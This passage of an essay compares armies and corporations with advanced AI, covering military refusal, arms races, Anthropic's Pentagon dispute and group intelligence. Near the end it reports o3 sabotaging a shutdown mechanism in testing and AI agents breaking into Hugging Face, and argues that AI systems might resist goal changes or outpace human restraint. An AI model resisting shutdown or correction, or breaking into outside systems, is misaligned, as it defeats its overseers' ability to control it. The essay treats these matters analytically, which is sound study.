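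We can therefore learn something by offering leaders the rule they say they need and seeing what they do. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes several versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a law that requires developers to test their models and stop if they find dangerous abilities. A leader who backs the voluntary version and lobbies against the law probably belongs in the third row. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for starting with regulation inside the United States, which would slow all American companies together. Leaders could then no longer use domestic rivals as an excuse, though they could still use China.

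A company that is ahead may support a rule because it keeps everyone else behind, so its support doesn't prove good faith. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. He also says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Support for a rule is better evidence of good faith if the rule would also restrict the supporter, for example by limiting how fast the supporter's own best model improves and letting outsiders check.

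A company with a comfortable lead and plenty of money has some room to slow down alone. If it uses all of that room to go faster, competition is a poor explanation for its speed, just as a firm that makes £10 profit on each heater can't blame its rivals when it leaves out a thermostat it could afford. Investors' money gives a company time, but they usually expect growth. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible share offering and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its building, while the heads of both companies were calling for a slower pace. How far founders can ignore their investors depends on who holds the voting rights.

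By these tests, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI look more like those in the first two rows than the third, since they have accepted outside evaluators and given up some weeks of training. But they have not yet had to obey a rule that made them lose their lead. When Anthropic floated the idea of a verified global slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*), a doubt that only a binding rule would settle.

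Governments would have to make that rule, and they compete too, most dangerously in arms races. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. Trump had already rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman replied indirectly by saying that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

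## How militaries direct their members, and when members refuse

Governments can fight wars only if many people will kill and risk death on command, and few people would do either for the wage alone. Mike Travers argues in *War and Nonhuman Agency* (Ribbonfarm, 2013) that armies have worked on this problem for thousands of years. He says they solve it by subduing each soldier's ability to decide for himself and replacing it with a command structure, so that morality and fear don't get in the way of violence.

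Drill is the oldest method. Eighteenth-century recruits practised loading a musket as a fixed series of movements until they could do it while the men beside them were dying. The American officer S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of riflemen fired at the enemy in a typical action of the Second World War. Trainers began using man-shaped targets that popped up and fell over when hit, so that firing would become a reflex. Historians later failed to find the records behind Marshall's figure, so nobody knows how reluctant those riflemen were or how much difference the new targets made.

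Rank and standing procedures make soldiers interchangeable. If a lieutenant dies, his sergeant takes over and the platoon carries on. War on the Rocks quotes the political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow as saying that an airline has failed if you need the pilot's name to know whether the flight will be safe.

Militaries also divide the act of killing among several people. In an American missile control centre, two officers check a coded launch order against codes from a safe and turn their keys together. Other people chose the target, which the two officers normally don't know. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for this job, asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. Objectors at the insurance company left by choice, but the Air Force took Hering off missile duty and later discharged him.

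Killing from a distance seems less easy than one might expect. Travers thinks drones horrify people because the pilots run no risk and drive home for dinner. But Jean Lin Otto and Bryant Webber found in 2013 that US Air Force drone pilots had mental-health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of manned aircraft, once they adjusted for differences such as age.

### Room for initiative

A commenter on Travers's essay, who appears to have served, replied that basic training is only the beginning of a soldier's education. The commenter said the command structure looks rigid from a distance but up close is more like a "jungle gym", with plenty of room for initiative. In the commenter's view, Travers had confused indoctrination with automation, because indoctrinated people, unlike automated ones, can still use their own judgment.

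One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but official doctrine supports it. Under the US Army's approach, called "mission command", a commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, and lets her subordinates decide how. Prussian officers developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when a battle could change faster than orders could travel. Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge so that supply lorries can cross the river, but he finds the bridge in ruins and a usable ford a mile upstream. Under mission command, he should hold the ford without waiting for permission.

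The captain has real discretion over means, and software that could only hold bridges would be a poor substitute for him. But his superiors still choose the ends, as in Simon's account of organisations, so this discretion doesn't help a captain who thinks the whole war is wrong.

American soldiers have a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and a court won't excuse them for obeying it. But a soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can face a court-martial, so in a doubtful case it is safer for the soldier to obey.

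### What Kennedy could order

Leaders depend on procedures too. Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) examines the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Allison argued that leaders mostly choose among things their organisations already know how to do.

President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners began with an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. The resulting plan required at least 500 flights and also targeted airports, storage depots and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed they would have to bomb widely in case the Soviets had moved some. When Kennedy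 asked again about a smaller strike, a general told him it could be no more than 90% effective.

In the second week somebody checked more carefully and found that the Soviets would need six days to move a missile and reassemble it. The staff reclassified the missiles as "movable", and the small strike became a real option. By then Kennedy had announced a naval blockade.

The manual wasn't the only reason for Kennedy's choice. Some advisers also thought a surprise attack would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse. The mistake didn't obviously make things worse, and it may have helped stop him from bombing Soviet troops.

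Allison's other evidence is less secure. Kennedy reportedly told the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more time to think. Allison inferred from where sailors first boarded a ship that the Navy probably hadn't moved it, but he admitted that the record was unclear. Bernstein contends in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the 1999 revised edition, which Allison wrote with Zelikow, doesn't explain the crisis.

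Critics have also pointed out that organisations extend what leaders can do. Kennedy needed the military to blockade Cuba, and its procedures gave him options as well as limiting them. When his staff had an extra week, they corrected the manual. Tsar Nicholas II had less time in the summer of 1914. By Allison's account, he could order the Russian army to mobilise fully or not at all, because it had no workable plan for partial mobilisation, and he didn't realise that full mobilisation meant war.

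### The body count

In Vietnam the procedures also determined what the generals knew. The war had no front line to push forward, so American commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point", after which their forces would kill or disable enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies could replace them. They counted bodies to estimate how close they were to that point.

Moïse's *The War in Numbers* describes how American forces counted enemy losses in Vietnam. Troops counted the enemy dead on the battlefield and reported the number to the American headquarters in Saigon. For every 100 bodies, headquarters added 28 more losses (35 by 1967) for wounded men who it assumed would die later or never fight again. Reporting low counts hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Some officers counted civilians who had died in the crossfire, and some invented figures. Norman Schwarzkopf,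 who later commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that when he told callers he didn't know his battalion's body count, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say something like 250. At the 1967 rate, headquarters would have turned that figure into about 340 enemy losses.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had held commands in Vietnam. According to Jones (2026), 64% of them replied, or about 111 people, though the bookseller World of Books gives 67%. Of the respondents, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the ratio of enemy to friendly deaths a misleading measure of progress. Even if none of the generals who didn't reply thought the counts were often inflated, about 39% of the whole group did.

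Some added comments, which History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces. One wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to keep their posts. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

The total may still have been roughly right. Moïse argues that the Americans never saw many of the people they killed, because artillery and aircraft killed them in places nobody inspected or their comrades carried the bodies away. These uncounted bodies may have balanced the invented ones. An article in War on the Rocks also puts the error at no more than 15 or 20%, but on the grounds that more of the count came from artillery and bombing than from small infantry patrols, and that officers assessed those strikes more cautiously. The two accounts differ on where the numbers came from, which is a reason not to put much faith in either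 estimate of the error.

Even an accurate body count would have been harmful. Commanders couldn't tell which units were achieving anything, and a dead farmer could help an officer's career as much as a dead soldier. But HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care. He later became the Army's chief of staff, so ignoring the count didn't always ruin a career.

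The crossover point also depended on the number of enemy soldiers, and here senior commanders caused the distortion. In 1967 intelligence analysts were moving toward an estimate well above 400,000, but headquarters had already given the press a figure of 297,000. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, had blocked an earlier increase because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. That autumn headquarters left militias and political staff out of the total, which fell to 235,852.

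On 31 January 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, official records listed 55,744 soldiers in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July, the office that kept those records had raised the January figure to 93,501. Moïse thinks that if headquarters had admitted in January how fast these forces were growing, people might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

### Three men who stopped

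Six weeks later, on 16 March 1968, American troops murdered several hundred unarmed villagers around My Lai. Their task force reported that it had killed 128 enemy soldiers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between a group of soldiers and some villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they started shooting. He then persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers out. When he reported what he had seen, a senior officer ordered the troops to stop killing.

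A few soldiers on the ground had also refused to shoot, but the killing went on around them. Thompson had advantages they lacked: he could see the whole village, he wasn't under the command of the officers there, and two armed men backed him.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he distrusted the new satellite system, which had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhausts. He kept a false warning from going up the chain of command as a true one, at a time when Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack. His decision may not have prevented a nuclear war, although people often say it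 did. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for confirmation from ground radar, which would have shown no missiles.

The story of Vasily Arkhipov is harder to establish. On 27 October 1962, during the missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but the submarine's crew apparently never received it. B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare it, and that Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain ever gave such an order. The evidence does not fully support the popular version, in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone voted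 no.

These cases show that one member can sometimes stop a procedure. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because officers who obey bad orders rarely become well known for it, and if everyone had obeyed a mistaken order to start a full nuclear war, nobody would be left to study it. We also hear less about the times when procedures worked. In 1979 somebody ran a training tape on a live American warning computer, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, as procedure required, and found no sign of one.

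Refusal can also be a mistake. Petrov was right because the missiles didn't exist, and a colleague who dismissed a real attack on similar grounds would have failed at his job. It matters that Petrov was an engineer who understood the warning system well enough to doubt it. The nurses who refused to give an overdose of a familiar drug also knew enough to question the order.

### Arms races

Even a soldier who can stop an attack can't stop the military competition that put the missiles there. Ribbonfarm's essay argues that the world's armed forces exist because each can justify itself by pointing to another. It compares wars to tornadoes, which form when conditions are right.

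The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, wrote equations for this process. In a simplified version, two countries each spend £10 billion a year for reasons of their own, plus a fraction c of whatever the other spent the year before:

next year's spending = 10 + c × rival's spending this year

If c is 0.5, each country ends up spending £20 billion. If c is 0.9, each ends up spending £100 billion, and if c is 1 or more, spending grows without limit. Spending can reach £100 billion without anyone in either country wanting it to, because each government decides only how strongly to react to the other. Neither general staff can reduce the total by itself without falling behind.

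But governments can deliberately change the equation. In 1922 the five main naval powers agreed to scrap battleships and build hardly any new ones for ten years. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev banned a class of missiles, and inspectors watched as the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty.

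Such agreements are fragile. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly enlarged its own programme. Richardson's equation suggests why countries are tempted to cheat. If both countries have a c of 0.9 and agree to spend £40 billion each, each would still prefer to spend £46 billion. Both are much better off than at £100 billion, but only as long as each can check the other's spending. So no single military can control an arms race, but political leaders can end one if they can verify that each side is complying.

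### Where AI enters

Armed forces now use AI to analyse intelligence and help choose targets. An analyst who spends three days assembling the evidence against a target has time to doubt it. If she gets a list of suggested targets from software instead, she can still say no, but she has less to base a refusal on. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied that it let a machine identify militants, and said that analysts made their own checks. Software could also give an officer grounds to refuse, for example by showing that a school is next to the target.

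An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so nobody can refuse at the moment of firing. Travers points out that armies have long used a crude version, the land mine, which follows the single rule of blowing up whoever steps on it. People can still refuse to lay the mine or launch the drone, but they must do so before they know who will die. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. That could have mattered at My Lai, where many of the soldiers wanted revenge for dead friends, but a machine that followed the orders the soldiers believed they had would have killed the villagers too.

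US policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so the judgement may consist of deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

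In 2026 the argument over limits came to involve the company that supplied the AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the military was using the company's model, Claude, extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. He refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He said such weapons might prove vital to national defence, but thought present AI systems were too unreliable for them.

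The Pentagon's position was that it must be free to put technology it has bought to any lawful use, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A serious argument for this is that voters and courts can hold a government to account for how it fights, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Commanders also can't plan around a tool that may refuse to work. After Amodei's refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon still kept using Claude to support the bombing of Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

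Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block authorised military work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

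Anthropic's refusal differs from Thompson's. Anthropic says that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use, so it doesn't claim a right to object to a particular air strike. It also couldn't easily do so because, as Lin found, it has no hidden access to models once they are running in national security systems. Like the designer who fixed the insurer's deadline, the company has to judge before seeing any particular case.

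A supplier is also easier to replace than an army's soldiers. Lin wrote in the ruling that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. If another company will sell the department a model without the two restrictions, Anthropic's refusal would delay the restricted uses for about as long as it takes to change suppliers.

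## How organisations compare with advanced AI in ability

Many arguments that AI is dangerous in itself depend on it being able to do things that no army or company can. According to Arbital, how well a corporation can do a task depends largely on whether the work can be split up. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the wiring. But in 2010, when people still played Go better than computers, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its best player for a match, and that player's colleagues would have added little. Arbital argues that the company would have lost to the world champion.

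A company today would use a program to play Go, so this comparison is with organisations that rely on people for their thinking, as nearly all did until recently.

### Why more people don't mean more speed

Suppose a new heater would take one engineer 100 weeks to design. Ten of those weeks go on steps that must follow one another, since nobody can choose the fuse before settling on a thermostat. Other engineers can share the remaining 90 weeks of work. With 90 engineers the job takes 11 weeks, and with a million it still takes slightly more than 10. In general, if a fraction s of the work is sequential, n workers finish it faster by a factor of

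speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

which can never exceed 1/s. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as an engineer gets round the limit because it also speeds up the sequential steps. Ninety copies of it would need 1.1 weeks.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains the difference with two terms from computer networking. Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency is how long a single item takes to pass through it. Sending a hard disk by post has high throughput but also high latency, and Miles thinks companies are similar. They react slowly enough that governments, which are also slow, can sometimes keep up with them, and this helps to keep them under control. Software could have both high throughput and low latency.

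The machine's advantage shrinks when it has to wait for physical processes. If five of the ten sequential weeks are spent running heaters until they fail, the 90 fast copies need 5.6 weeks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, accept that AI researchers would likewise have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

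### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. The team played whichever move got the most votes, and each side had about a day per move. More than 50,000 people took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Arbital cites the game as an example of how little it helps to add more people to this kind of work.

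In his essay *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen draws nearly the opposite lesson. Nobody on the World team, which chose its moves by vote, was as strong as Kasparov, and most voters were far weaker. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Yet Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and he said he had put more effort into this game than any other. A few years earlier, Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten a similar crowd.

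Nielsen thinks the World Team did better because it was better coordinated. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of its four official advisers, read the public forum, corresponded with grandmasters, and kept a public tree of possible moves with the best arguments for and against each. From the 10th move to the 50th, the team played whatever she recommended. Some readers of the essay replied that Kasparov had really been playing Krush and a few grandmasters. One who had voted in the game said he had stopped reading the other advisers by about move 18.

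Chess ratings roughly show how surprising the game was. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, where a draw counts as half a point. One commenter put Krush 300 to 400 points below Kasparov, and Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who helped her, about 150 below. Against Kasparov, those ratings give Krush an expected score of about 0.12 and Khalifman about 0.30. The World Team could still have drawn at its 54th move, so it may well have played better than either would have alone. But this was a single game, and a day per move gave weaker players time to catch their mistakes.

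The team then lost because it trusted its coordinator. On move 54, Krush recommended a losing move, and the voters chose it over the other three advisers' suggestions, any of which would have kept the draw.

Nielsen says the World Team was arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his best. Even if he is right, fifty thousand people together played at about the level of one extremely good human player, which is roughly what we would expect from Arbital's account.

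### The best of a thousand ideas

Miles has a simple model of why numbers help so little. Suppose the quality of one person's idea averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a company asks several people and uses the best idea it gets. If their ideas are independent, the results are:

| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
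| 1,000,000 | 197 |

Miles quotes lower figures from a simulation, about 135 for a thousand people, but the pattern is the same. The first nine extra people add 31 points, and the last 999,000 add 32.

Miles thinks even this overstates what companies can do. Colleagues with similar training tend to find the same problems hard, and if the quality of their ideas has a correlation of 0.75, the best idea from a thousand of them reaches only 132. Someone in charge also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move helped it win the game. Miles says a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected that move, even if an employee had suggested it.

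Companies can sometimes avoid this problem by testing. A drug trial can show that patients recover even if nobody at the company thought the compound was promising. But nobody can run a hundred trials of a merger or a war. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee.

### Measuring the intelligence of groups

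Psychologists have tried to measure how well groups think. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examines whether groups that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, as individuals do. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements, then played draughts against a computer.

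A single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, about as much as general intelligence accounts for among individuals. It had a 0.52 correlation with how well the groups played draughts. The correlation was only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the cleverest member's intelligence, and either could have been due to chance. A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor. Groups scored higher on it if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

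Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples and found that Woolley and her associates had reproduced this result in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. They combined the eight samples that compared the factor with later performance and got a correlation of 0.26, half the original figure for draughts. The correlation for members' average intelligence was even lower, at 0.06, but only five samples had measured it, and earlier reviews of a larger literature had found a correlation of about 0.28.

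*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) supports the original finding with data from 5,279 people in 22 studies. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it used only the original team's own studies. When they tested 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the results better than one. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many ordinary people score near the top of the test that uses photographs of eyes, so it may not tell them apart very well.

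Woolley's experiments give some reason to think that a group's results depend on how its members talk to each other as well as on how clever they are, which fits what Krush did for the World Team. But the experiments didn't test whether groups beat their best member, and a group of five people is very different from an army.

### Where organisations fit among Bostrom's superintelligences

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described three forms that superintelligence could take:

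- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general fields.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

Organisations don't think faster than their members, and the World Team's example suggests that they don't think in ways beyond a human being either. They most resemble the collective form of superintelligence, though no existing organisation can meet Bostrom's definition or Growiec's. Bostrom did suggest that present-day humanity might come close by the standards of the Pleistocene.

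Bostrom also thought that the parts of a collective might eventually form a single mind if they became integrated enough. People can't integrate their minds very far, because they have to put nearly everything they tell each other into words.

### An organisation without meetings

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as more capable than any organisation. It would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would do so perhaps ten times faster. They think one way to reach superintelligence is an AI organisation, in which several AI agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. Such an organisation could have a corporation's breadth without its slow communication.

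At the heater firm, the directors saw only an amber mark in place of an engineer's four pages. A thousand people can form 499,500 pairs, too many for everyone to keep in touch, so large firms add layers of managers who pass summaries upward. Language models can already take in several books in seconds, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. Such an executive at the heater firm could have listened to all twenty-one complaints and so learned about the baby.

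An AI organisation could also grow by copying its members. A human firm that needs a hundred more engineers has to find and train them, whereas an AI organisation with enough computers could copy its best AI engineer, including everything that engineer had learned. The copies could then share what each of them went on to learn.

But copies probably have similar ideas. If their ideas had a correlation of 0.99 in Miles's model, a thousand copies would score only about 106, which is lower than the score for ten independent people. Genewein and colleagues say that how much near-identical models gain by working together is an open question. In current groups of AI agents, the specialists are often the same model with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

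Some of the achievements they list from 2026 fit this description. AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. This is the kind of work Boeing does well, because it divides into pieces, and a computer can check many of them. OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, looks harder to divide. If it holds up, it may be better evidence of how capable the individual models have become than of how well they work together.

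Copies of an AI agent might agree with each other more than colleagues do. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the employees who took the greatest legal risks wouldn't get all the benefit, so they would have a reason to refuse. Copies of one agent might have no such conflict, depending on what they want. They can cooperate fully if they all want a factory to produce more heaters, but if each wants a high score for itself, they are rivals, much like colleagues competing within a company.

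### Improving the machinery of thought

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI could help improve itself. It could redesign its own code and chips, add to a store of reusable knowledge, or divide its work more efficiently. Organisations already do the last two. The heater firm can write a better manual or hire a thermostat specialist, but it can't change how its engineers' brains work. According to Arbital, companies that try something similar tend to end up with more bureaucracy instead of better executives.

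An AI system that improved its own design could use the improved version to make the next improvement. Nobody knows how far this would go. Genewein and colleagues think progress might stall once the results are beyond human ability, if nobody can judge them quickly and reliably. Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

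### Differences of degree and of kind

Some of these differences are matters of degree, but others involve things that an organisation of people can't do at all.

| Ability | Difference | Argument that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Degree, but possibly enormous | AI could act before people can respond |
| Copying | Kind | One capable AI could quickly become a large workforce |
| Bandwidth between parts | Degree, unless the parts merge into one mind | An AI organisation could grow without losing coordination |
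| Unity of purpose | Degree | No member would refuse, leak or resign |
| Self-improvement | Kind, where AI redesigns itself | AI could improve faster and faster |
| Strategic skill | Degree, unless AI makes plans people can't follow | AI could defeat everyone who opposed it |

Some arguments about AI risk depend on only a few of the differences in this table, or on none. Wells Fargo's branch staff did a great deal of damage by pursuing a proxy, even though they worked at human speed and with ordinary human skill. A ruler who wanted an army that never refused orders would need AI that could be copied and would act with a single purpose, but it would not have to be cleverer than a soldier.

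An AI would need much more ability than a corporation has to overpower everyone else. A corporation's rivals, regulators and customers can restrain it because they think about as fast as it does and are together far stronger. Arbital argues that an AI project two months ahead of its nearest rival might not be restrained in this way. If its system thought 100 times faster than people do, it could do nearly 17 years' worth of human thinking in those two months.

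## What the comparison shows about misaligned AI

Some corporations have for decades held off people who tried to restrain them, even though no corporation can fit 17 years of thinking into two months. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the fossil-fuel industry to explain why AI worries him. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that we should think of the industry as an AI system to which society gave the fixed objective of maximising profit. He calls it "a machine that has human components" and says it has outwitted the rest of the human race.

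### An industry that resisted correction

Written out as an argument, Russell's example goes like this:

1. Society gave fossil-fuel companies a fixed objective, profit, which left out things people care about, such as a stable climate.
2. The companies pursued profit capably enough to defeat people who tried to correct them.
3. AI developers also give their systems objectives that leave things out.
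4. So a capable enough AI system could defeat people who try to correct it.

The second premise is well supported. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported in 2023 that 63 to 83% of the global-warming projections Exxon's scientists made from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. For much of that time, the company told the public that the science was uncertain. The first premise is too strong, since few corporations maximise anything consistently. But Russell doesn't need it to be exactly true, because a company can defend a profitable business very well without finding the most profitable one.

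The third premise comes from his technical work. Russell argues that in real applications, people can't specify a machine's objective completely and correctly. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want, because they have a reason to let people stop them. Suppose an AI system that runs the heater firm is deciding whether to launch a new model. It estimates an 80% chance that the launch would gain the owners £10 million and a 20% chance that it would cost them £20 million, and it knows that the owners can tell which. If it launches without asking, the expected gain is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20), or £4 million. If it lets the owners stop a bad launch, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10, or £8 million. A system that was certain the launch was good would expect to gain nothing by letting them intervene, and to lose something if they might stop it by mistake.

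This remedy wouldn't have worked on the oil companies. Their executives could easily guess that people didn't want their homes flooded, but nobody paid them to act on it. Uncertainty about what people want makes a system defer to them only if it is trying to give them what they want. The industry is therefore a better example of a system that isn't trying to do that than of one that misunderstood its instructions.

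A simpler explanation for the harm is that some people gained from it. Suppose a coal-fired power station earns its 100 owners £10,000 a year each and costs 100,000 people downwind £50 a year each in medicine and dirty washing. It does exactly what its owners want, causing £5 million of damage to make £1 million of profit. This is a conflict between two groups of people, and a tax would deal with it better than better-written objectives would. Customers gain too, so they may also oppose such a tax. In December 2018 the French government dropped a rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests, many by people who had to drive to work.

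The power station is misaligned if it should serve everyone, because the state created the corporate form for the public's benefit, but not if it should serve only its owners. Russell takes the view that it should serve everyone, which is reasonable, but people who disagree can accept everything he says about oil companies and learn nothing from it about AI. Wells Fargo would have been a better example, since its false accounts eventually hurt its own shareholders as well as its customers.

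Corporations also accept correction when it doesn't cost them much. DuPont, the largest maker of the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, opposed limits for years and then supported an international limit in 1986, probably in part because it expected to sell the substitutes. A company can change its product and keep making money. But if developers replace an AI system's goal, the system will stop pursuing the old one, so by the standard of the old goal it loses everything. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a paper on how the law might tell AI agents apart, gives this as the reason a system might resist having its goals changed.

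Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The experiment bears on Russell's conclusion more directly than anything an oil company did. When the researchers changed the instruction from "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down", the model resisted less. A result that depends so much on a word or two doesn't prove a settled wish to survive. But people can now test directly whether AI systems resist correction, and use the oil industry only to illustrate the answer.

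Russell has since gone further and, according to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, thinks AI has become capable enough to achieve its objectives, whatever they are. The example of the oil industry can't support that claim, because governments can still tax the industry. The claim also doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's ability to pause its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

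### Fear as a self-portrait

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's story about an AI system designed to pick strawberries. The system keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it has covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks Musk was unknowingly describing a technology company.

1. Technology leaders imagine that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing to reach its goal.
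2. They run their own companies in that spirit.
3. So they have projected their own attitude onto the machine.
4. So their fear tells us about capitalism and not about AI.

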